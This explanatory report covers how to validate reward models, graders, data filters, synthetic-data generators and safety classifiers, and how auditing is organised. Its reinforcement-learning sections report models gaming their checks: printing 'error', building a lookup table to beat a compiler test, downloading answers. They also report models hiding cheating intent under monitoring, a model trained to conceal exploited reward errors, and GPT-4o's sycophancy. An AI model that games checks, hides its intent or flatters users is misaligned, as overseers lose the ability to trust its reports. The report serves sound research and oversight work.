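They trained a small Llama model with one of the reward models from the earlier study and subtracted a penalty for length. The Llama model's reward was *R* − *λ* × (tokens ÷ 100), where *R* is the reward model's score and a token is a word or part of a word. They did four training runs at each of *λ* = 0, 4 and 8.

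| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes, probably because expressions of doubt make answers longer and reward models already score them low. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a company that relied on that test would have concluded that the penalty worked without doing any harm. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, and the effect could be smaller or larger elsewhere.

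Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule this out. They held the reward model, the correction and the test answers constant and varied only the main model from which training starts. In their construction, four starting models lead to four outcomes: a clean improvement, an improvement with a side effect, a shift to another bias, and an overcorrection that lowers quality. The scores on the fixed answers are the same in all four cases, even if the testers know the true quality of each answer.

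A validation therefore covers a reward model together with the main model it will train. If the company starts its next chatbot from a different base, it should reopen the reward model's validation. The hash check would not trigger this, because the reward model's file will not have changed.

To tell the four outcomes apart, reviewers need to compare what the main model writes after training with the correction and after training without it. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using best-of-*n* or a short training run on at least two starting models from different families. They also recommend measuring length, confidence and flattery as well as quality, though this would miss changes in any other trait.

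Few developers of corrections have done this. None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted elsewhere. The researchers retested one published correction for length by comparing answers to the same prompt, as training does. After the correction, the four newer reward models scored longer answers lower, and in three of them the link with length was stronger than before. Across all answers, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04, so that measure alone would have suggested that the correction worked. The researchers also retested the method from *One Bias After Another*, a paper several of them co-wrote, and it improved results for only four of the five reward models.

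### A main model that skews its own reward

All of these tests take the human choices as given. However, labellers judge answers that the main model wrote, and they record which answer is better but not why. If the main model's best answers share some irrelevant trait, the reward model can learn to reward that trait.

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately built such a case. When a prompt contained "can you", the model they trained gave either a good answer that mentioned AI or a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the higher-ranked answer mentioned AI, and in 0.1% only the lower-ranked one did. Human judges produced a similar imbalance, 36% against 1.3%.

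The reward model trained on these pairs scored the answer that mentioned AI higher in 77% of new pairs with otherwise similar content. Best-of-16 sampling raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 20% to 60%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 100%. The researchers repeated the best-of-*n* experiment with nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and a drive for self-preservation, and all nine grew.

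A paired test would have caught that reward model, but not the problem Hahm and colleagues found in a further experiment. They took four reward models from other developers, all of which scored answers without the word "AI" higher in matched pairs. When these reward models chose among the skewed model's own answers, the share that mentioned AI still rose, because the answers that used the word also tended to be better. The problem came from combining the reward models with that model's answers, since the reward models were sound on their own.

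The skewed model was artificial, and Hahm and colleagues do not establish whether ordinary training ever produces one. Still, even a modest link between the trait and quality tripled the share of biased answers, and the effect appeared when only 5% of the pairs in a dataset were skewed. Their detection method had a false-alarm rate of 56%, which is too high for practical use.

As a simpler precaution before training a reward model, reviewers can list the words and claims that appear far more often in winning answers than in losing ones. An imbalance of 41% to 0.1% would stand out. Labellers could then compare extra pairs in which good answers lack the overrepresented word or claim and poor ones contain it. When Hahm and colleagues made the two kinds of answer equally good, the bias did not grow.

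### Testing graders before and during a run

Software graders usually have no human choices to hold out, so reviewers need other tests. One good test is to submit answers that deserve no credit, such as an empty file, the same reply to every question, or a program that always reports failure. In *Avalon-M1*, one practice environment asked the model to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level program format. Printing "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that result.

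Scoring rules can also reward guessing. Another Avalon environment scored programs that judged whether cryptographic test cases were valid, multiplying the share of valid cases accepted by the share of invalid cases rejected. A program that accepts every case correctly gets 1 × 0 = 0, but one that flips a coin gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The developers calculated that a coin-flipper would have scored about eight times as much as a partly working program. Adding the two shares and subtracting 1 solves the problem, because accepting every case then gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and flipping a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.

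The Avalon team had audited its environments before training, but it discovered many kinds of fault only when the main model exploited them. During the run, the team merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. The most common fault, found in 60 environments, was that error messages or other feedback showed the model some form of the reference answer. In 34, the grader scored answers incorrectly or the task was broken. Language-model graders caused problems in 11, for example by returning no verdict.

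Publicly available environments had these faults too. In one, the developer had inserted a bug for the model to repair, but a single standard command restored the original code.

Some exploits were ingenious. One task was to write a C compiler. The test programs were public, and the grader guarded against memorised answers by renaming the variables in each program. An agent ran an existing compiler on the public programs, stored the results in a table, and looked them up with a key that ignored variable names. The table matched all 518 altered programs and earned 1,247 points, while the best honest attempt earned 289. The developers then altered the structure of the programs as well, and the table failed on 98.6% of them. They consider freshly generated test programs the only complete fix.

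When the team closed one loophole, the model often used another. After they removed later versions of the code from one set of repair tasks, 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the answer from the internet. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, and the rest scored 0.05. A reviewer who checks only that the old loophole is closed can easily miss the new one. The Avalon team rebuilt the work from the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment and examined what it did. This takes little work and helps find new tricks, because they are most likely to appear in the sessions with the highest scores.

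Low scores need checking too. If a server fails and the grader returns a zero, the training algorithm uses that zero as if it measured the quality of the model's work. These failures often depend on what the model was doing, so they push its behaviour in a particular direction rather than averaging out.

Avalon's figures come from its own developers and count only the faults they found, but they do show that graders need checking after launch as well as before. Monitors that read the main model's reasoning can help during the run, but developers should be careful about training against them. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* reports that penalising a model for thoughts about cheating did not stop most of the cheating and taught the model to hide its intent. Developers can more safely use what a monitor finds to repair the grader.

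A simple way to monitor a reward model is to have people compare this week's chatbot with last week's on a few hundred prompts. If the reward keeps rising but people stop noticing improvement, the chatbot is probably exploiting an error in the reward model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

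OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how a small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer and user feedback adds 2. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery changes the total by −0.8 + 0.4, or −0.4, so training discourages it. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the change is −0.6 + 0.8, or +0.2, so training encourages it. Neither signal has changed, so validating each separately would give the same results as before. OpenAI's account includes no weights or test scores, so outsiders cannot check the explanation.

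OpenAI's automated tests before release generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. This trial was a weak check because it measured whether users were pleased, and the new reward signal had trained the model to please them. The same weakness affects any pipeline that tests a model only on what its reward signal trained it to do. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

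A paired test would probably have helped. Reviewers could have taken a few hundred answers, added praise or agreement without changing the advice, and checked whether the *combined* reward went up. A short training run followed by a sycophancy measurement would have been a stronger test, because it would also have included the other changes in the update. Checking accuracy on held-out data would not have helped, since a model that predicts thumbs-up ratings well will predict that people like flattery.

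The testers' vague warning was the only check that worked, and the testers did not have the authority to stop the release. JPMorgan's reviewers also noticed the spreadsheets but still approved the model. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the user trials look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process.

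### Judging a reward model by the model it trains

A developer could object that most of this testing is irrelevant. A reward model exists to train another model, so the only fair test is to train that model and see how it behaves. Good evidence supports this objection. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which the reward model with the highest score on the original RewardBench produced the weakest main model, and they prove that tests on fixed answers cannot settle how the trained model will behave.

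The objection is right about the final verdict and is a good argument for short training runs, but it doesn't justify skipping the other tests. Many faulty reward models would fail on a few thousand paired answers, which cost far less than a full training run. The finished model also reveals little about the cause of a problem. OpenAI had the faulty GPT-4o, all its training records and every reason to find the fault, yet in its published explanation it said only that each change may have played a part. The imagined company also uses its reward model to select practice prompts, so the chatbot's answers are not the reward model's only product.

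Tests of the finished model can also fail, especially if training has taught the model to conceal what it learned. In the auditing experiment mentioned earlier, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit a list of supposed errors in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only send it questions failed.

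*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the experiment with a public Llama model. The researchers first trained it on invented documents that described 52 reward model errors, such as higher scores for answers that recommend films or include needless decimal places. The model then exploited even errors that the researchers had left out of the later training examples. Before it learned to hide this behaviour, an automated questioner could easily get it to explain itself. Afterwards, it almost never confessed, even when the questioner knew what it was hiding.

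The researchers found an internal feature that became active when the model exploited one of the errors. They did not ask any auditors to work from this clue, so nobody knows whether it would have led them to the answer.

In both experiments the researchers invented the errors, so there was no faulty reward model to examine. A real pipeline would have one, and a reviewer with access to it could test it directly. For example, the model in these experiments put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. To look for the cause, a reviewer could use the reward model to score a few hundred recipes with and without chocolate in an afternoon.

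## Testing data filters, synthetic-data generators and safety classifiers

Reviewers can find many faults in a reward model or grader by testing it on a few hundred well-chosen answers. Data filters and safety classifiers are harder to check by sampling because the content they are meant to catch is rare.

### The arithmetic of rare pages

Suppose the imagined company filters 1 billion web pages, of which 0.1% contain hazardous technical material. The filter catches 95% of the hazardous pages and wrongly removes 1% of the rest.

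| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous pages | 950,000 | 50,000 |
| Harmless pages | 9,990,000 | 989,010,000 |

Fewer than 9% of the removed pages are hazardous, and 50,000 hazardous pages remain in the data, even though both error rates look respectable. Only about one in 20,000 kept pages is hazardous, so a reviewer who reads 3,000 of them at random has an 86% chance of finding no hazardous ones.

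A clean sample limits how high the miss rate could be. If a share *p* of the kept pages is hazardous, the chance that *n* random pages include none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* trials without a failure, then, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result known as the *rule of three*. For 3,000 pages the limit is 0.1%, which was the share of hazardous pages before any filtering, so the reviewer's clean sample barely rules out that the filter did nothing.

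To bring the limit down to one in 20,000, the reviewer would have to read 60,000 pages and find nothing. Running the filter on pages that experts have already identified as hazardous takes much less work. If it catches 950 out of 1,000, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, so the true rate for such pages is probably between 93.6% and 96.4%.

A filter's test result holds only for pages that resemble the examples used. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Deep Ignorance* when they built a filter for biology related to weapons. Their expert-chosen examples were almost all scientific papers, but the same knowledge could also appear in a lecture or an exam. They therefore had a language model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, and added labelled web pages.

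Their filter also shows how much a test set can overstate precision. Its first stage flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. On the test set, it caught 98% of the relevant documents, and 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. But more than a third of the test documents were relevant, a far higher share than on the web. The same list flagged 8.42% of the documents in the actual training data. If 0.1% of the training documents were relevant, as in the example above, little more than 1% of the flagged documents would be relevant.

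### What a filter wrongly removes

The loss of 9.99 million harmless pages would matter less if the filter removed them at random, so reviewers should compare removal rates by topic, dialect and source. If a filter removes 20 of 2,000 harmless pages from one group and 60 of 2,000 from another, it is almost certainly treating the two groups differently.

*Data Caricatures* (2025) tested 16 automated filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions came from developers who had used Wikipedia as an example of good text. An automated classifier had picked the test texts, which weakens the comparison. When people checked that classifier's most confident picks in another dataset, they found features of African American Language in fewer than a third. The filters may also have rejected some texts as junk, regardless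 of dialect. Reviewers who copy this test should have speakers of the dialect check the texts first.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined web sentences that mention gender or region. Among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, a list of sexual terms accounted for 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences. The researchers deliberately oversampled sentences on which the filters disagreed, so this figure is not an error rate for the web as a whole. The annotators also judged single sentences, whereas a filter usually drops a whole page.

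A company with text to spare may accept a filter that wrongly removes many documents. It should still know which subjects and people those documents cover, because general tests of the chatbot may include too few questions about them to reveal the loss.

### Training with and without the filter

Reviewers can find out what a filter keeps the main model from learning, which counting pages does not show, by training two models that differ only in whether the filter was on. Researchers call this comparison an *ablation*. O'Brien and colleagues ran one with models of 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), each trained on 550 billion tokens.

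| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options hidden | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, then a classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on the biology questions, so they showed almost no knowledge of the subject. Their scores on general tests fell little or not at all. Building and running the two-stage filter added 0.83% to the computing used for training.

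Always choosing the longest option scored 46% on the original test, and three other models all got the same 405 questions right when shown only the options. O'Brien and colleagues left those 405 questions out of the multiple-choice scores above. The model trained with the word list scored 49% on them, so including them would have made it seem to know more than it did.

A filter that passes this test has kept the knowledge out of the model, but a user can put it back. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Someone with a copy of the model can also try to restore the knowledge by training it further. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as safeguards added after training withstood. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026)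 reports experiments suggesting that resistance depends partly on how a model's internal numbers are scaled, even when the scaling leaves the answers unchanged, so missing knowledge, the usual explanation, may not be the only cause.

Filters can remove individual words instead of whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in and removed either medical documents or just the medical words within documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, the word-level filter left a model about as good at medical text as an unfiltered one trained with a 7,000th of the computing, compared with about a 30th for the document filter. When Rathi and Radford later taught the models to refuse health questions, the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions, a side effect that ordinary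 tests would miss. Reviewers should therefore put both models of a pair through the later stages of training before comparing them.

*How much does a leaky filter leave behind?* Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, give a formula. If *f* is the fraction of a skill's examples that remains, then

odds(*f*) = *f* × odds(1) + (1 − *f*) × odds(0)

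where the odds are those of a right answer, and all the models have made equal progress on everything else. Suppose a model trained on all the examples is right 90% of the time, which is odds of 9, and one trained on none is right 50% of the time, which is odds of 1. A filter that catches 95% leaves *f* = 0.05, so the odds are 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.4, and the model is right 58% of the time. Most of what remains comes from the rest of the training data, and a perfect filter would not remove it.

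The formula worked without adjustment for a chess rule and for the capitals of countries, but it was far off for several other skills. Marosi and Antal conclude that filtering delays a skill but does not prevent it. Their chess models that had never trained on the right responses to check later learned them with less than 8% of the data a new model needed, and more advanced models needed even less.

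In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make relearning harder by suppressing the unwanted knowledge while the model trained on filtered text. At 1 billion parameters, the model needed more than 20 times as much data to relearn that knowledge as it did with filtering alone. A reviewer would have to validate the suppression separately, since it changes the model directly.

Averages can hide topics on which a filter has little effect. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. The largest model became clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, while its results on other proteins did not change much. But on one of these tasks, the researchers could be confident of a loss in only one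 family of viruses, and they found almost none in some others. A reviewer who saw only the average would have approved the filter for families it hardly affected. Restoring the lost ability by training on the removed proteins took little compute.

### What small trial models can predict

No company will train its largest model twice to test a filter, so the comparison has to use smaller models. This seems to work for withheld skills. Marosi and Antal measured the delay in models of up to 1 billion parameters and used the results to predict it fairly accurately for a model with 7 billion.

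The effects of quality filters are less predictable. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a small sample of the web and on five filtered versions of it. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on four of the filtered versions than on the raw text, with no sign that this would ever reverse. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the raw text than on any filtered version, if trained for long enough. Someone who tested the filters only on the smallest model would have chosen the wrong data for the larger ones.

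The reversal may not affect today's training runs. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the entire crawl they sampled from could beat training on data from a standard filter at around 10³⁰ operations, about 30 million times what O'Brien and colleagues used to train one model. Still, reviewers should ask for trials at three or more sizes and look at the trend. In the ranking, the imagined company's quality classifier got a 0 for later checks because trial models would almost certainly expose a bad classifier. If every trial model is tiny, a 1 would be fairer and would move the classifier into tier 1.

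*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that filtering an entire field of science out of training data gives durable protection, but filtering out toxic text or narrow topics does not. A good test result for a biology filter is therefore no reason to expect that filtering out insults will make a chatbot polite.

Developers have published little that would let outsiders judge these systems. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none explained precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had tested the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists filters for duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future versions.

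### Traits that pass through synthetic data

Ordinary mistakes in synthetic data are usually common enough to find by sampling. If people check 300 random question-and-answer pairs and find no wrong answers, then by the rule of three they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. But a generator can pass on a trait to a model trained on its data even when every item looks fine.

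Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes their procedure:

1. The researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
2. They ask it for something unrelated, such as continuing a series of numbers.
3. They train a "student" model on the teacher's replies.
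4. They ask the student about animals.

The student can come to favour cats, even though it trained only on numbers and the researchers had filtered out any explicit reference to cats.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting out identical. In a simplified version, let *d* be the change in the teacher's parameters that gave it the trait, and let *J* be a table of how much each output moves when each parameter changes. On the number prompts, the teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by roughly *Jd*. A student that starts as a copy of the original and takes a small step to reduce the squared gap between its outputs and the teacher's moves in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The product of that direction with *d* is |*Jd*|², which cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If the student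 starts from different parameters, its *J* is different and this guarantee no longer holds.

Later work has partly overturned the idea that teacher and student must share a starting point. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave small models a favourite animal and varied what teacher and student had in common. They compared the students with control students whose teachers had no such preference.

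| Relation between teacher and student | Runs in which the preference exceeded that of every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting numbers, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting numbers, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

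The result in every row is well above chance, but the effect is much stronger within one model than between different models. The strongest transfers between different models often came after long training that also made the students worse at language, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

Much of the signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's series with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, and 40% to 92% of the effect remained in one family of models. Someone reading the series one by one would see nothing unusual.

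Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that it disappears when training adjusts the whole model instead of only the small add-on used in LoRA, a training method that uses less computing power. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared start is required after all. Tang and colleagues have counterexamples to both claims, but these mostly involve harmless preferences in models far smaller than a commercial chatbot. Nobody has settled how often ordinary training passes on a trait that matters.

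Even so, there is a strong case for recording the generator's identity. The data don't show which model generated them, and the risk depends heavily on how closely the generator is related to the main model. The generator's name alone may not be enough. In one experiment, Tang and colleagues wrote the same preference into teacher models' training documents in different ways, and teachers with about the same preference passed on quite different amounts of it. The generator's inventory entry therefore needs as much detail as the reward model's, including its training data.

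The entry should also name any model that only selected data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports that researchers have passed on traits by having a biased model choose among existing examples. The entry should also name models that teach by scoring. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies the probability of each possible next word. Tang and colleagues found that preferences transferred this way in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Developers use the method in practice. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes training one teacher for ability and another for safety, then having the final model learn from both, so an inventory would need to list each teacher separately.

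Good records also make detection easier. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a method that averages over datasets generated by the same teacher. It assumes that the teacher's trait pushes the student in the same direction in every dataset, while the effects of the different tasks cancel out. Using the method requires knowing which datasets came from the same generator.

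A company can test a generator directly by following the design of these experiments. It trains one copy of its main model's base on the generator's data and another on similar data from an unrelated generator, then asks both a wide range of questions about preferences, flattery and safety. The range matters because passing on one trait can also pass on related ones. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found consistent clusters of such traits. If the two copies answer alike, the generator has probably not passed on any of the tested traits to that base at that stage of training. Reviewers would need to repeat the test for a different base, since Tang and colleagues found teachers that had little effect on one version of a model and a larger effect on another.

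### Error rates of safety classifiers

A safety classifier has two basic error rates. The *missed-harm rate* is the share of harmful messages that it lets through, and the *false-refusal rate* is the share of harmless ones that it blocks. Suppose the imagined company handles 10 million messages a day, of which one in 10,000 is harmful, and its classifier misses 5% of harmful messages and blocks 0.5% of harmless ones. Each day, the classifier lets through 50 harmful messages and blocks about 50,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of the messages it blocks are harmless.

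The false-refusal rate is easy to measure because nearly all traffic is harmless. In 10,000 random messages, reviewers would expect about 50 wrong refusals, which is enough to place the true rate between roughly 0.4% and 0.6%. The same sample would contain only about one harmful message, so to measure the missed-harm rate, reviewers again need a collection of known examples, most of which experts have to write.

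Auditors also need the company's own definition of harm. Stranisci and colleagues ran three public classifiers of similar size on 257,210 web sentences that no data filter had flagged. One classifier labelled 3,921 of them unsafe, and another labelled 10,800. Two of the three agreed fairly well, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but Meta's Llama Guard scored only 0.34 and 0.30 with the others. Its categories come from Meta's usage policy, and over two-thirds of its unsafe labels concerned intellectual property or privacy. Annotators would have kept 91.3% of the sentences that the classifiers flagged. The sentences were tested without context, so the results are not false-refusal rates for a chatbot, but they show that a classifier validated against one company's policy may be badly wrong under another's.

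The average missed-harm rate also doesn't show where a chatbot's weak spots are. People who want to misuse the chatbot look for these, so reviewers should too, choosing each test based on the result of the last. Ordinary statistical methods are unreliable for this kind of testing, because someone who keeps testing until a result looks significant will eventually get one by chance.

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) solve this by treating the audit as a series of bets. Suppose the company claims that its classifier catches at least 90% of every sizeable kind of harmful request, and a reviewer suspects that it catches only 60% of some kinds. The reviewer starts with a stake of 1, then repeatedly picks a kind of request and tests a random example. A miss multiplies the stake by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and a catch multiplies it by 0.6/0.9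 = ⅔. If the catch rate really is 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × ⅔ + 0.1 × 4 = 1, so the reviewer cannot expect to gain. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however the reviewer picks the tests and whenever they stop. Three misses in the first five tests would bring the stake to 4³ × (⅔)² ≈ 28, which is good evidence against the claim.

In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a sound conclusion after only 20 observations. The method is less useful for proving that a classifier is good. Finding no weak spot is evidence about the reviewer's search method. It supports the company's general claim only if that search would eventually have found any weak spot that existed, so a pass from a weak team gives the claim little support.

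Classifiers also use computing power. A model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads, so a classifier with 8 billion parameters that reads everything passing through a main model that uses 100 billion per token adds about 8% to the computation. A first stage that needs little computation and forwards one message in ten to the classifier would cut this to under 1%, much as the word list did for O'Brien and colleagues. But any harmful message the first stage misses never reaches the classifier, so reviewers must test the two together.

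### Whether the tested version is running

Testing a safety classifier is useful only if customers' messages go through the same version with the same settings. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran software that reduced emissions during official tests, as a warning about rigged evaluations. An AI company's deployed classifier can also differ from the tested one without any cheating, through configuration drift, for example if an engineer raises the blocking threshold during an outage and forgets to lower it again.

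Comparing the hash of the deployed classifier's file with that of the validated version catches a swapped model, but it can miss changes to the threshold, written policy and routing rules, which are often stored elsewhere. The company should hash these together with the classifier's file. Reviewers can then send test messages through ordinary customer accounts, without warning the team that runs the classifier, and compare the logged scores with those from the validation. If one server in a hundred skips the classifier and messages go to servers at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 test messages will reach that server.

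The logs also allow a broader check. Every reply the chatbot sent should have a matching classifier record, and a reviewer can count the replies that don't. If the list of replies comes from the main model's logs and not the classifier's, this check would also expose a whole product or internal tool that runs without protection, as OpenAI's cybersecurity tests ran without some of its monitors. Vadlamani and colleagues call this kind of work an *operational audit* because it examines the data pipelines, logs and other infrastructure around a model. The results cover only the period checked, so the company should automate the comparison and run it every day.

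## Who does the checking and what they need to see

The engineers who built the imagined company's reward model could run most of these tests, probably faster than anyone else. But they are unlikely to test for a flaw they have already overlooked, and a bad result would delay their own launch. Effective challenge takes expertise, independence and standing. No kind of reviewer is strong on all three, so the company has to divide the work among several kinds.

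### Four kinds of reviewer

A validation team inside the company is in the best position to run the tests. Its members can read the training code, use the company's computers and quickly get answers from the builders. They can also finish testing before training starts, whereas an outsider who finds a faulty reward model a month later can explain the damage but is too late to prevent it. However, internal validators work for the people who want to launch. JPMorgan's Model Review Group was separate from the traders and still approved their model under pressure. It helps if validators report to someone other than the head of training and can block a training job without asking permission.

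An internal audit function checks the process and reports to the board. Its staff are under less pressure from the launch schedule than the validators, but few of them know enough machine learning to tell a thorough validation from a thin one. They can therefore find the paperwork in order and miss faults in the system. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Equifax, a credit bureau that had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach but left known security holes unpatched.

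An outside auditor can vouch for the company more credibly than its own staff can, and one who audits several developers learns what good practice looks like. But outside auditors depend on the company for access and often for their fees. They may also not know the code well enough to ask the right questions.

A government evaluator is the only one of the four that a company can't replace with a friendlier one, and it may know about classified threats. Brundage and colleagues note that British and American government testers have found problems that developers then fixed before release. An agency could also collect the same measurements from several developers and compare them, as bank regulators did with data that exposed biased estimates on loans that several banks shared. However, agencies struggle to hire specialists and keep up with new methods, and politicians may pressure them. Agencies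 can also fail to use the evidence they have. The OCC, for example, received JPMorgan's emails about its new model and asked no questions. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly so that no single institution controls all oversight of AI.

### Internal audit at an AI company

Gomez and colleagues divide what internal auditors could examine into three layers. Model-level audits cover a model's behaviour and abilities, and whether the tests and classifiers around it work. System-level audits cover access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response. Governance-level audits cover who makes decisions and who can overrule them. For the imagined company, the reward model's validation would belong in the model layer, the hash check in the system layer, and a decision to start training despite an open finding in the governance layer.

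Model-level audits give the most direct evidence about danger, but they cost the most, delay releases and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheap and stay valid longer, but on their own they can miss a broken classifier.

The company also has to choose between in-house and outside auditors. An in-house team keeps sensitive material inside the company, but outsiders may doubt its independence. If its auditors come from the technical teams, they may check controls they helped to design, unless the company makes them wait before auditing their old work. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it doesn't know the company's systems and needs copies of, or access to, its most sensitive material. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

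Gomez and colleagues think an internal chief audit executive who can bring in outside specialists gives the most flexibility. This seems right for auxiliary systems, because a company might need an expert in reward models for only a few weeks a year.

Professional standards require internal auditors to reassess an organisation's risks at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends a quarterly review. Auditors typically examine high-risk areas every year and low-risk ones every two or three years. This schedule is slow for an AI developer. If the company replaces its reward model every six weeks, a yearly audit will examine about one version in nine.

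Yearly audits still suit things that change slowly, such as whether validators can really stop a launch. Gomez and colleagues suggest more frequent audits for a few fast-moving risks, and quick six-to-eight-week reviews after an incident. They also discuss continuous auditing, in which software constantly collects and checks the evidence.

### Four levels of assurance

Outside audits vary widely in what they can rule out. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit report know how far to trust it. The costs and dates below are their January 2026 estimates, and they describe the costs as very uncertain.

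| Level | Duration | Main access | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety classifiers on or off; company statements about training | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals; samples of logs and training data; interviews across departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
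| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and computing records; authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors rely mostly on what the company tells them. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic failures in safeguards and obvious discrepancies between a company's policies and its documents. They cannot rule out undisclosed systems or deliberate concealment. They would know about the imagined company's reward model only from what the company wrote about it.

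At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. This can reveal carelessness, hand-picked results and policies that nobody follows. By sampling training logs, they might find that the company trained with version 4.2 of the reward model when reviewers had validated only 4.1. But the auditors assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. If one of 200 systems has a serious fault and they pick 20 at random, they have a 90% chance of missing it.

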